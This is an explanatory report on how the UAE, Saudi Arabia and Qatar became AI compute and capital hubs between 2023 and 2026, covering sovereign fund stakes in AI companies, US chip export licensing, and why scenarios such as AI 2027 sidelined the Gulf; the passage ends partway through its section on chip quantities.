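# The Gulf States as AI Compute and Capital Hubs, and Why AI Scenarios Left Them Out

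## The Gulf's rise in AI and the scenarios that left it out

Between 2023 and 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, with Qatar some way behind, invested heavily in artificial intelligence (AI) companies and planned to host some of the world's biggest data centres. All three are Gulf monarchies whose economies rely largely on oil and gas. They depend on American chips, which can't be shipped to them without the US government's permission, so they also began bargaining with Washington. Several widely read scenarios of AI development from the same years focused on the United States and China, and gave the Gulf a passive role or left it out.

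The gap between AI scenarios and the Gulf's actual role was widest in the spring of 2025. On 3 April the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI systems might overtake humans at nearly every mental task before the end of the decade. In one of its two endings, the Middle East, Africa and South America can only watch uneasily in February 2028, aware of "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". Six weeks later, on 15 May in Abu Dhabi, President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus of AI data centres. It would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

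A 2025 ceremony and a plan for 5 GW do not refute a scenario about 2028, because most of that capacity is not yet running. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (MW), or 4% of the plan, were complete. *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* (Telecompaper) reported that they were only entering commissioning, the testing before a site opens. It is therefore an open question whether the scenario writers missed anything, and the answer depends partly on what kind of text a scenario is.

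### What it means for a scenario to miss something

A forecast states how likely something is, or gives a best estimate of a quantity at a date, so anyone can score it when the date comes. A scenario describes one possible course of events, with so many actors, dates and turning points that some of its claims are almost certain to be wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that "much of this is guesswork". They started from the present and kept asking what would happen next, repeatedly scrapping the draft and starting again until they had a story they found plausible. They first wrote the ending in which the two countries keep racing. Because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful course, they then added one in which the leading American company slows down. The sentence about the Middle East appears only in this second ending, and it gives no probability that the Gulf will be irrelevant in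 2028.

In practice, the two kinds of text overlap. *AI 2027* opens by predicting that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Its notes include checkable figures, such as a score of 65% for the AI agents of mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assign the United States and China shares of the world's computing power. When a scenario relies on such figures, readers can fairly ask where the Gulf appears in them.

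People who say a scenario "missed" the Gulf may mean that it never mentions the region, which a text search can check. Such an omission is an error only if the Gulf later does something that would change the scenario's story.

Being "left out" may mean that the Gulf appears only as background, as one name in a list of onlookers or as part of a "rest of the world" row. This can happen even when good information is available. *Compute Forecast*, part of the later scenario project Europe 2031, lists the UAE's 5 GW and three Saudi sites of 1 to 1.5 GW by name. It then counts them in a "rest of the world" category that reaches around 11% of global computing power by the end of the decade.

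Or they may mean that the scenario gives the Gulf the wrong role. It could describe the Gulf as a bystander when it was a financier and host, or as an independent AI power when it was a landlord to American companies. This is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove, because it requires a view of the Gulf's real role. For a passage set in 2028, some of the evidence does not exist yet.

The sentence in *AI 2027* is certainly background, but it is debatable whether it also gets the Gulf's role wrong. Someone could accept every fact about Gulf money and building sites and still defend the sentence, arguing that control of the most capable AI systems is what counts in that story by 2028, and that a country hosting other people's machines controls none of them. A critic could reply that whoever supplies scarce money, electricity and sites can set terms. Judging between these views requires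 knowing what a host of data centres provides.

### Chips, data centres and their units

Today's AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were first made to process images, and Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, explains that they now do the calculations for both training and running large models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the model for users afterwards. Both use processing power, called compute, and the leading companies need a great deal of it for each. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. A data centre is the building that holds the chips and the power supply, cooling and network links they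 need.

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100. They don't simply count chips because each generation is faster than the last. The H100 is still the standard unit, though it is now an old product and brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100e in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. With 1 million H100e, a company could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. The world's total passed 15 million H100e in January 2026 and reached around 20 million by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

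The other common unit is electrical power. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026) notes that a single AI chip uses about as much electricity as a suburban household, and a large site holds hundreds of thousands of them. Developers must secure land and a power supply years before they know which chips they will install, so they announce projects in gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that 1.9 GW would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. At that rate, the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus would supply about 4 million. At full capacity, the campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

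H100e and gigawatts convert only roughly. The world's 15 million H100e in January 2026 needed a little over 10 GW, or about 1.5 million per gigawatt. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company runs 2.5 million on 2 GW in late 2025, or 1.25 million per gigawatt. The ratio rises as chips become more efficient, so a gigawatt of capacity that opens in 2028 will provide more compute than one that opened in 2025. At the early 2026 ratio, a finished 5 GW campus would hold a little under half as much compute as the world had then.

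Announced capacity is what a government or company has promised, approved capacity is what the United States has licensed chips for, and operating capacity is what is running. Mixing them gives absurd results. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking from a data-centre company, lists the UAE as having 23.1 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire planet in May 2026. The same ranking lists about 188,000 chips for the country, so each would have to do the work of more than 120 H100s. The larger figure, if it means anything, counts planned capacity.

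Compute does not necessarily belong to the country that hosts it or to the company whose models run on it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that five American hyperscalers (operators of very large cloud data centres) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. In Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company is building the campus and American companies will help to operate it. The Emirati and American governments have reserved the compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so the UAE would host 5 GW without having all of it at its own disposal.

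### Money, electricity and American permission

Much of the Gulf's money for AI comes from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Gulf governments fill them mostly with oil and gas income and invest the money at home and abroad, so that their countries still have income when oil demand declines. Zalayat estimates that the ruling families of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar control roughly $3.5 trillion in sovereign wealth. Few other investors can pay for AI infrastructure as easily or commit to it as quickly.

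The same three states have surplus cheap electricity, empty land, and a position on the undersea cables that connect Europe, Asia and Africa. They lack engineers and must recruit abroad. Summer temperatures around 50 °C mean that cooling takes a lot of water and power.

Soliman describes the Gulf's interest in AI as a hedge against the decline of oil. Zalayat adds a security motive. For decades the Gulf supplied energy and the United States supplied protection, but Washington did not respond when Iran attacked Saudi oil facilities in 2019, and Gulf rulers concluded that their oil no longer guaranteed American help. Data centres that American companies rely on might guarantee it instead. This idea was soon tested when war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. By September the Emirati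 authorities were reconsidering the layout of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Opinions differ on how much this changes. Justin Alexander completed a broadly optimistic assessment, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026), in late February and kept its main conclusion when he published it in April.

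The Gulf states cannot make AI chips themselves. Two competing American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the most advanced ones on general sale. Factories in Taiwan do most of the manufacturing, but US export law applies to products containing American technology wherever they are made. A seller therefore needs an export licence from the US Department of Commerce to ship controlled chips to a given buyer abroad.

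Washington's chief worry has been that the technology would reach China. According to Zalayat, the United States discovered in 2022 that the Emirati company G42 had passed technology to the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei, and that this technology had helped China improve its missiles. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to the Gulf, but the Trump administration has favoured them, partly to keep Chinese suppliers out. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the largest approval of 2025 to 19 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed one Emirati and one Saudi company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Zalayat expects the two countries to want hundreds of thousands. They also continue to buy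 cheaper Chinese equipment and cloud services, partly because a later American president could restrict chip exports again.

### The main Gulf bodies

A handful of names recur in almost every deal. All of them are state bodies or stand close to a ruling family.

- G42, founded in 2018, is the Abu Dhabi technology group that is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it.
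- Khazna Data Centers is the G42 company that puts up the buildings.
- MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment firm for AI, which G42 and the state-owned investor Mubadala launched in 2024.
- The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.
- Humain is the PIF's AI company. With the developer DataVolt it has begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
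- The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the backer of Qai, a national AI company.

G42 is building the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. The project's partners are Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (G42, 2025).

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: the Biden administration brings the Gulf states under its licence requirement for advanced AI chips.
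- 2024: G42 and Mubadala launch MGX. Microsoft says that it will invest $1.5 billion in G42, a sum Varma, in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, records.
- 3 April 2025: the AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027*.
- May 2025: Saudi Arabia establishes Humain, and on 15 May the US and UAE presidents unveil the Abu Dhabi campus.
- 19 November 2025: the US Department of Commerce approves chip exports to G42 and Humain.
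- February and March 2026: the Iran war begins, and Iranian attacks damage two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain.
- September 2026: Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plan for the campus.
- December 2026: Khazna announces the completion of the campus's first two buildings.

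## How Gulf sovereign money reached AI companies

A Gulf state's surplus oil money goes into its sovereign wealth fund, and either that fund or a specialised firm then buys shares in an AI company or a data centre. In 2024 the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) sent $313 billion abroad, or 13% of their GDP, according to Alexander. Their sovereign funds manage more than $5 trillion.

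Much of this wealth reaches AI companies only indirectly. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the largest Gulf fund, has around $1.2 trillion. Alexander calculates that if its American investments follow the market, it could hold more than $50 billion in the seven biggest US technology companies. But when a fund buys listed shares, the money goes to their previous owner, not the company. The company benefits only because demand for its shares supports their price, which makes borrowing easier.

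### MGX and its counterparts

Abu Dhabi wanted a separate vehicle for taking direct stakes in AI companies. It conceived MGX in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). G42 had led the emirate's AI business until then, but the sums had become too large for a private company, so Abu Dhabi brought in Mubadala. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, who controls G42, also chairs MGX, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), so he oversees both the investing and the building. Soliman calls MGX a $100 billion firm, but that figure is a target for assets under management, not its starting capital.

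MGX no longer invests only Abu Dhabi's money. It closed its first fund in mid-2026 with $49 billion from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026). Abu Dhabi had not relied on outside investors in this way before, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). The outside investors include pension funds. Counting the whole $49 billion as Gulf money would therefore overstate the Gulf's contribution, but MGX has not published how much came from the region. The figure also consists of commitments, which investors normally pay in stages as the manager finds investments.

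Saudi Arabia and Qatar divide the work differently. The PIF created Humain mainly to build AI at home, and Humain has absorbed the AI arm of the national oil company, Aramco. The QIA itself buys stakes in AI companies, and in December 2025 it launched Qai for infrastructure. The three states have no common plan and may compete for the same deals.

### The stakes, deal by deal

None of the Gulf funds publishes the size of its individual investments. The PIF has to report its listed American shares every quarter, and those filings show that it has sold its holdings in Nvidia and Microsoft. For private companies, the usual evidence is a press release that gives the total raised and a list of investors. The table lists the size of each deal separately from the Gulf investor's contribution, which is rarely known.

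| Date | Gulf investor | Investment | Size of whole deal | Gulf investor's part | Paid or pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mubadala | Anthropic shares owned by FTX | Not applicable | $500 million | Paid, to FTX |
| October 2024 | MGX | OpenAI | Not given; valuation $157 billion | Undisclosed | Paid |
| November 2024 | Funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi | xAI | Not given; valuation $50 billion | Undisclosed | Paid |
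| January 2025 | MGX | Stargate, in the US | $500 billion over four years | Undisclosed | Pledged |
| September 2025 | QIA | Anthropic | $13 billion | Undisclosed | Paid |
| October 2025 | MGX | Existing OpenAI shares | $6.6 billion | Undisclosed | Paid, to shareholders |
| October 2025 | MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority | Aligned Data Centers | $40 billion | Undisclosed | Purchase since completed; $5 billion more pledged |
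| January 2026 | MGX | xAI | $20 billion | Undisclosed | Paid |
| January 2026 | Saudi Arabia | xAI | Not applicable | $3 billion for 1.2% | Paid |
| February 2026 | MGX and QIA | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX: reportedly hundreds of millions | Paid |
| March 2026 | MGX | OpenAI | $122 billion | Under $10 billion | Committed |
| May 2026 | MGX and QIA | Anthropic | $65 billion | Undisclosed | Investment announced |
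| November 2026 | MGX | Anthropic's stock market listing | $81.3 billion | Undisclosed | Paid |

In the first of these deals, Mubadala bought 5.3% of Anthropic from FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange that was selling its assets, including a large block of Anthropic shares. The money went to FTX, not Anthropic. Direct funding from the Gulf came later. In September 2025, QIA (2025) announced its first investment in Anthropic, as part of a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion, and Anthropic listed it among the significant investors. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion, with MGX as one of the co-leads. MGX invested again in the $65 billion round in May, according to GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead it. QIA also joined that round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic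 in $65bln funding round*.

Outsiders have to estimate MGX's holding in Anthropic from a few press reports. Two days before the February round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* cites a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November, the shares' first day of trading. If the February purchase was the main one, even $900 million of shares would have had to rise more than twentyfold in nine months to produce that gain, and by May the company's valuation had risen only about two and a half times. Most of the gain must therefore come from shares that MGX acquired earlier, or from purchases far larger than the one Bloomberg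 described.

Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property developer Damac, bought $50 million of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. At that valuation, Mubadala's $500 million purchase would be worth roughly $30 billion if it paid the same price and kept every share.

MGX had made five further investments in OpenAI by May 2026, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). In at least one of them, MGX bought shares from existing shareholders, so OpenAI received no new money. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI* covers that sale, which totaled $6.6 billion and valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

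The latest investment was part of the $122 billion of "committed capital" that OpenAI (2026) announced in March. MGX was one of six co-leads, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank anchored the round. MGX belonged to a group that was to supply only about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). Bloomberg names eight investors in the group, and an equal split among them would give MGX $1.25 billion, about 1% of the round.

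Among Gulf investments in AI companies, the price is clearest for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Saudi Arabia paid $3 billion for a 1.2% stake in January 2026, which implies a valuation of $250 billion, five times the valuation that funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi had invested at fourteen months earlier. MGX also took part in xAI's $20 billion round, and its board later discussed xAI's merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company (Aletihad, 2026). The merger made xAI's Gulf investors part-owners of SpaceX.

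Data centres can absorb far larger sums than these funding rounds. MGX was a founding partner of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres that OpenAI and Oracle announced at the White House in January 2025. Alexander writes that MGX is pledging tens of billions of dollars to data centres in the United States, but it is not public how much of that it has paid into Stargate. There is firmer evidence of Gulf investment in Aligned, one of the largest American data-centre operators, with about 5 GW of operating and planned capacity. MGX, the Kuwait Investment Authority and other investors agreed to buy the company in October 2025 and have since completed the purchase.

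Gulf funds have also bought into data centres elsewhere. QIA joined a $7 billion buyout of the Hong Kong-based operator ESR. In France, MGX is developing a campus with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral. The partners first planned 1.4 GW and now say it could reach 3 GW.

### What the investors get in return

Gulf sovereign funds have profited from their AI investments, at least on paper. In a few cases they have already received the cash. Mubadala and the American firm KKR jointly bought CoolIT, which makes liquid cooling for data centres, in 2023 and sold it in 2026 for $4.75 billion, about fifteen times their investment. MGX owns stakes in three direct competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it can profit whichever of them does best. This suits a state that is hedging against the decline of oil.

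The Gulf funds don't get formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, reports that a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so even an investor with a gain of $20 billion can be outvoted on them. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and the shares held mainly by strategic business partners carry none.

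Informal influence is harder to judge. Soliman argues that stakes in AI companies give Gulf states an early view of new technology and opportunities to collaborate. Stakes can also accompany commercial deals. xAI, for example, has agreed to a 500 MW data centre project with Humain, though no public evidence shows that the Saudi investment was a condition of the deal. The UAE's investment in the United States also helped it bargain for chips. In the French project, however, Mistral will have priority access to the computing power, rather than the Gulf investor MGX.

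### Why AI companies wanted the money

Alexander estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs at least $10 billion to $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, more than four times what they invested in 2023. They can pay for part of this with profits from their older businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses. In March 2026 OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, so its $122 billion funding round equalled about five years of revenue at that rate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had made $1.4 trillion in data-centre commitments.

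Anthropic's filing showed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Heavily indebted governments have little to spare for AI projects, and even the largest technology companies are borrowing. In the Gulf, a few senior people can commit a fund's cash. Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, held a meeting with about 45 AI companies in February 2026. One message reported afterward was that Silicon Valley now saw the Gulf funds as active partners with their own expertise, though this praise deserves some skepticism because QIA was the host.

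In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to investors, including the UAE government, about expanding the world's capacity to make chips. One person familiar with the plan told the newspaper that it might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The lower figure roughly equals the total assets of Gulf sovereign funds. The Gulf money that can be traced to OpenAI came through ordinary share purchases instead, starting with MGX's in October 2024.

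### Anthropic's argument with itself

Anthropic was slower to seek Gulf money. It had presented itself as the more cautious company, and in 2024 it refused money from Saudi Arabia, according to The American Bazaar, which cites an earlier CNBC report. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them.

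In July 2025 *WIRED* obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that the decision would "enrich dictators" and called this a real downside, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he argued that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

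In the message, Amodei also worried that the hope of money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company. He proposed taking purely financial investment and refusing if they asked for anything more.

The reply relied on a prediction that Gulf money would make a large difference to Anthropic's position, and the known figures give little support for that prediction. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion on hand. If MGX did invest hundreds of millions in February 2026, it supplied at most about 3% of that round, and Anthropic could probably have raised that sum elsewhere. But Amodei had to decide in mid-2025, when nobody could know how eager other investors would be. QIA's contributions are also unknown, and a well-known lead investor may attract others.

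The objection has held up better, since MGX's paper gain of $20 billion is the kind of enrichment that Amodei said he was not thrilled about. The voting rules can reassure people who feared that Gulf rulers would gain control of a leading AI company, but not those who thought it wrong to make the rulers richer.

### Pledges and traceable money

Gulf governments have publicly pledged far larger sums. In March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion that May and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. The first Saudi deals on the White House's list included nearly $142 billion of American arms, which is a purchase rather than an investment in the usual sense.

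The Emirati pledge is easier to test because it covers a fixed period of ten years. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion comes to $140 billion a year, or about $240 billion by early December 2026. Even on the far too generous assumptions that MGX had already spent its whole first fund in the United States, that all the money in the fund was Emirati, and that MGX had bought Aligned alone, the total would be only $89 billion, or 37% of that amount.

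A more realistic estimate starts from MGX's plans. 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, an article on a Chinese financial site that draws on Bloomberg, reports that MGX intends to invest up to $10 billion a year. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* (2026) says up to 80% of MGX's portfolio is meant for American projects. It is a promotional publication, so that share is unlikely to be understated. At those maximums, MGX would have invested about $14 billion in American projects since the pledge, or 6% of what an even pace would require.

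The missing money may still be real, since the pledge covers more than AI, other Emirati funds invest without publishing details, and spending may rise in later years. Investments by private companies may also count, such as the at least $20 billion that Damac has promised for American data centres. But before the 2026 war, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the UAE's government to run surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years, or about $32 billion a year. Those surpluses would cover less than a quarter of the amount pledged per year. The UAE would have to make up the rest by moving existing wealth into the United States, borrowing, or counting investments it would have made anyway.

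### What limits the supply

Projects at home compete for the same money. At Alexander's cost per gigawatt, the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost at least $50 billion to $100 billion, as much as the portfolio MGX hopes to manage, and Saudi Arabia's 6.6 GW target at least $66 billion to $132 billion. Foreign partners will pay for some of this. Saudi Arabia has less money to spare than Abu Dhabi because its government has been running budget deficits while paying for large construction projects.

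In the longer term, oil income limits how much Gulf funds can invest in AI, and the war has made that income less predictable. Alexander expected the IMF to revise its forecasts, but not necessarily downwards for every country, because a lasting rise in oil prices could leave some Gulf governments better off. Their funds also receive dividends and repayments from old investments, which they can put into AI even in a bad year for oil. In late May 2026, the site that carries 卜's article ran a headline about an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund selling billions of dollars of American shares, and suggested that the fund was short of cash. The sale is weak evidence of a cash shortage, because the fund may have sold the shares to buy something else.

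Abu Dhabi's AI investments did not visibly slow. MGX closed its fund $4 billion above target four months after the war began, joined Anthropic's May round, and bought more shares when the company listed in November. The Chinese business outlet 界面 reported in *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The listing raised $81.3 billion, well over one and a half times the size of MGX's first fund, and gave Anthropic a source of capital that does not depend on the Gulf.

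## How access to American chips was bargained for

A Gulf fund can buy shares in Anthropic at the market price, but advanced Nvidia chips can reach Abu Dhabi only if the US government permits the shipment. Since 2023 the Gulf states have negotiated for that permission. Their offers have included breaking with some Chinese suppliers, investing in the United States and accepting American supervision of their data centres.

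### Who decides on a chip licence

The seller, which may be a chip company, a server maker or an American cloud provider, applies for an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls. The application names the goods, the quantity, the recipient and the final user. BIS shares it with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and each can object. If the departments can't agree, the dispute moves up through committees of more senior officials and can end with the president. One sceptical department can therefore slow a sale, but it can't stop one the president wants.

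As conditions of approval, BIS can limit the number of chips, specify the site, require security measures and regular reports, exclude certain customers and set an end date. According to Zalayat, before the US government approved Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300), it required Saudi Arabia and the UAE to keep the chips physically separate from any system that uses Huawei technology.

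This gives Washington a veto it can use repeatedly, because chips fall behind within a few years and a country that wants to keep up needs permission for each new generation. No other country sells an equal product in large numbers. The Gulf states can't get around the veto by paying more, but they can offer the US government other things it wants. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

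### Concessions to the Biden administration

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A year later it extended the rules to the UAE and other countries, out of concern that China might obtain the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing country groups to extend the rules. The new controls covered all of group D:4, which is for countries that raise concerns about missile technology and already included the Gulf states.

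According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, the controls effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and major projects stopped or fell behind. Chinese companies then offered the Gulf AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Both sides of the later dispute could cite this episode, because it showed that American pressure hurt and that China would try to fill any gap.

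G42 responded quickly. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of hardware from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centres (Fortune, 2023). He also accepted responsibility for protecting any data that American partners shared with the company.

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 followed in April 2024. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it among several deals between American and Emirati companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies gave both governments binding security assurances. This let a large American company, with its own export licences to protect, watch G42 from the inside. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would fully separate from China, according to Fortune.

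In September 2024, President Joe Biden received the UAE's president in Washington and recognised the country as a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India held at the time. The status did not exempt the UAE from chip licensing requirements.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals. Most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, was in the middle tier, where each country had a limit on how much it could buy.

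The rule set that limit at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027 combined. This measure is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit came to roughly 50,000 H100e per country. A government could double its limit to 100,000 by signing a security agreement with Washington.

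Large buyers could get around the country limit by accepting more scrutiny. A company based in a middle-tier country could apply to become a "validated end user", and if it met the security requirements, it could install up to about 320,000 H100e in a country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could get a separate approval to build in the middle tier, as long as they kept at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country.

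None of these limits took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement. In July 2026, the BIS under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

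The withdrawal removed the numerical limits, but the Gulf still needed licences because BIS continued to enforce the older requirement for the D:4 group. BIS also kept a November 2023 rule under which a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips, even in the UAE. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 guidance, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

### The agreements of 2025 and the wait for licences

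Trump toured the Gulf in the same week as the withdrawal. The American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, under which the UAE promised strict measures to prevent the diversion of chips or their computing power to forbidden users. The two governments also said they would work together on "Know-Your-Customer" checks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. These checks matter because a customer can use a chip over the internet without possessing it.

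The Saudi side of the tour was more commercial. Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, and the Saudi and Emirati deals together involved hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain*. News agencies reported a preliminary plan for the UAE to receive 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027 and perhaps 2030, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

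The announcements did not license any chip exports. In October 2025 the United States approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The approvals came after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investment. They did not cover G42, even though it had been publicly cutting ties with Huawei for almost two years. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had "gold-standard" security and could safely own the chips as well as house them.

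G42 and Humain received their approvals on 19 November 2025. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting the United States at the time (Business Recorder, *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE*, 2025). In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador welcomed the approval and listed his country's investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo that favours the approvals, argues that they mattered partly because they set a precedent for later deals.

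### The quantities in H100-equivalents

The diffusion rule used processing performance as its unit, while the later agreements and approvals used numbers of chips, so comparing them requires a conversion. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and each graphics processor in a GB300 system performs about 5,000 trillion, so each GB300 processor counts as about 2.5 H100e. The table also applies this factor to the reported Emirati plan, assuming all the chips would be of that generation.

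| Limit, plan or approval | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, ordinary limit for one country | 2025–2027 in total | Not counted in chips | 50,000 |
| Diffusion rule, with a security agreement | 2025–2027 in total | Not counted in chips | 100,000 |
| Diffusion rule, one validated company in one country | By the end of 2027 | Not counted in chips | 320,000 |
| Reported plan for the UAE, all buyers | Each year | 500,000 | 1.25 million |
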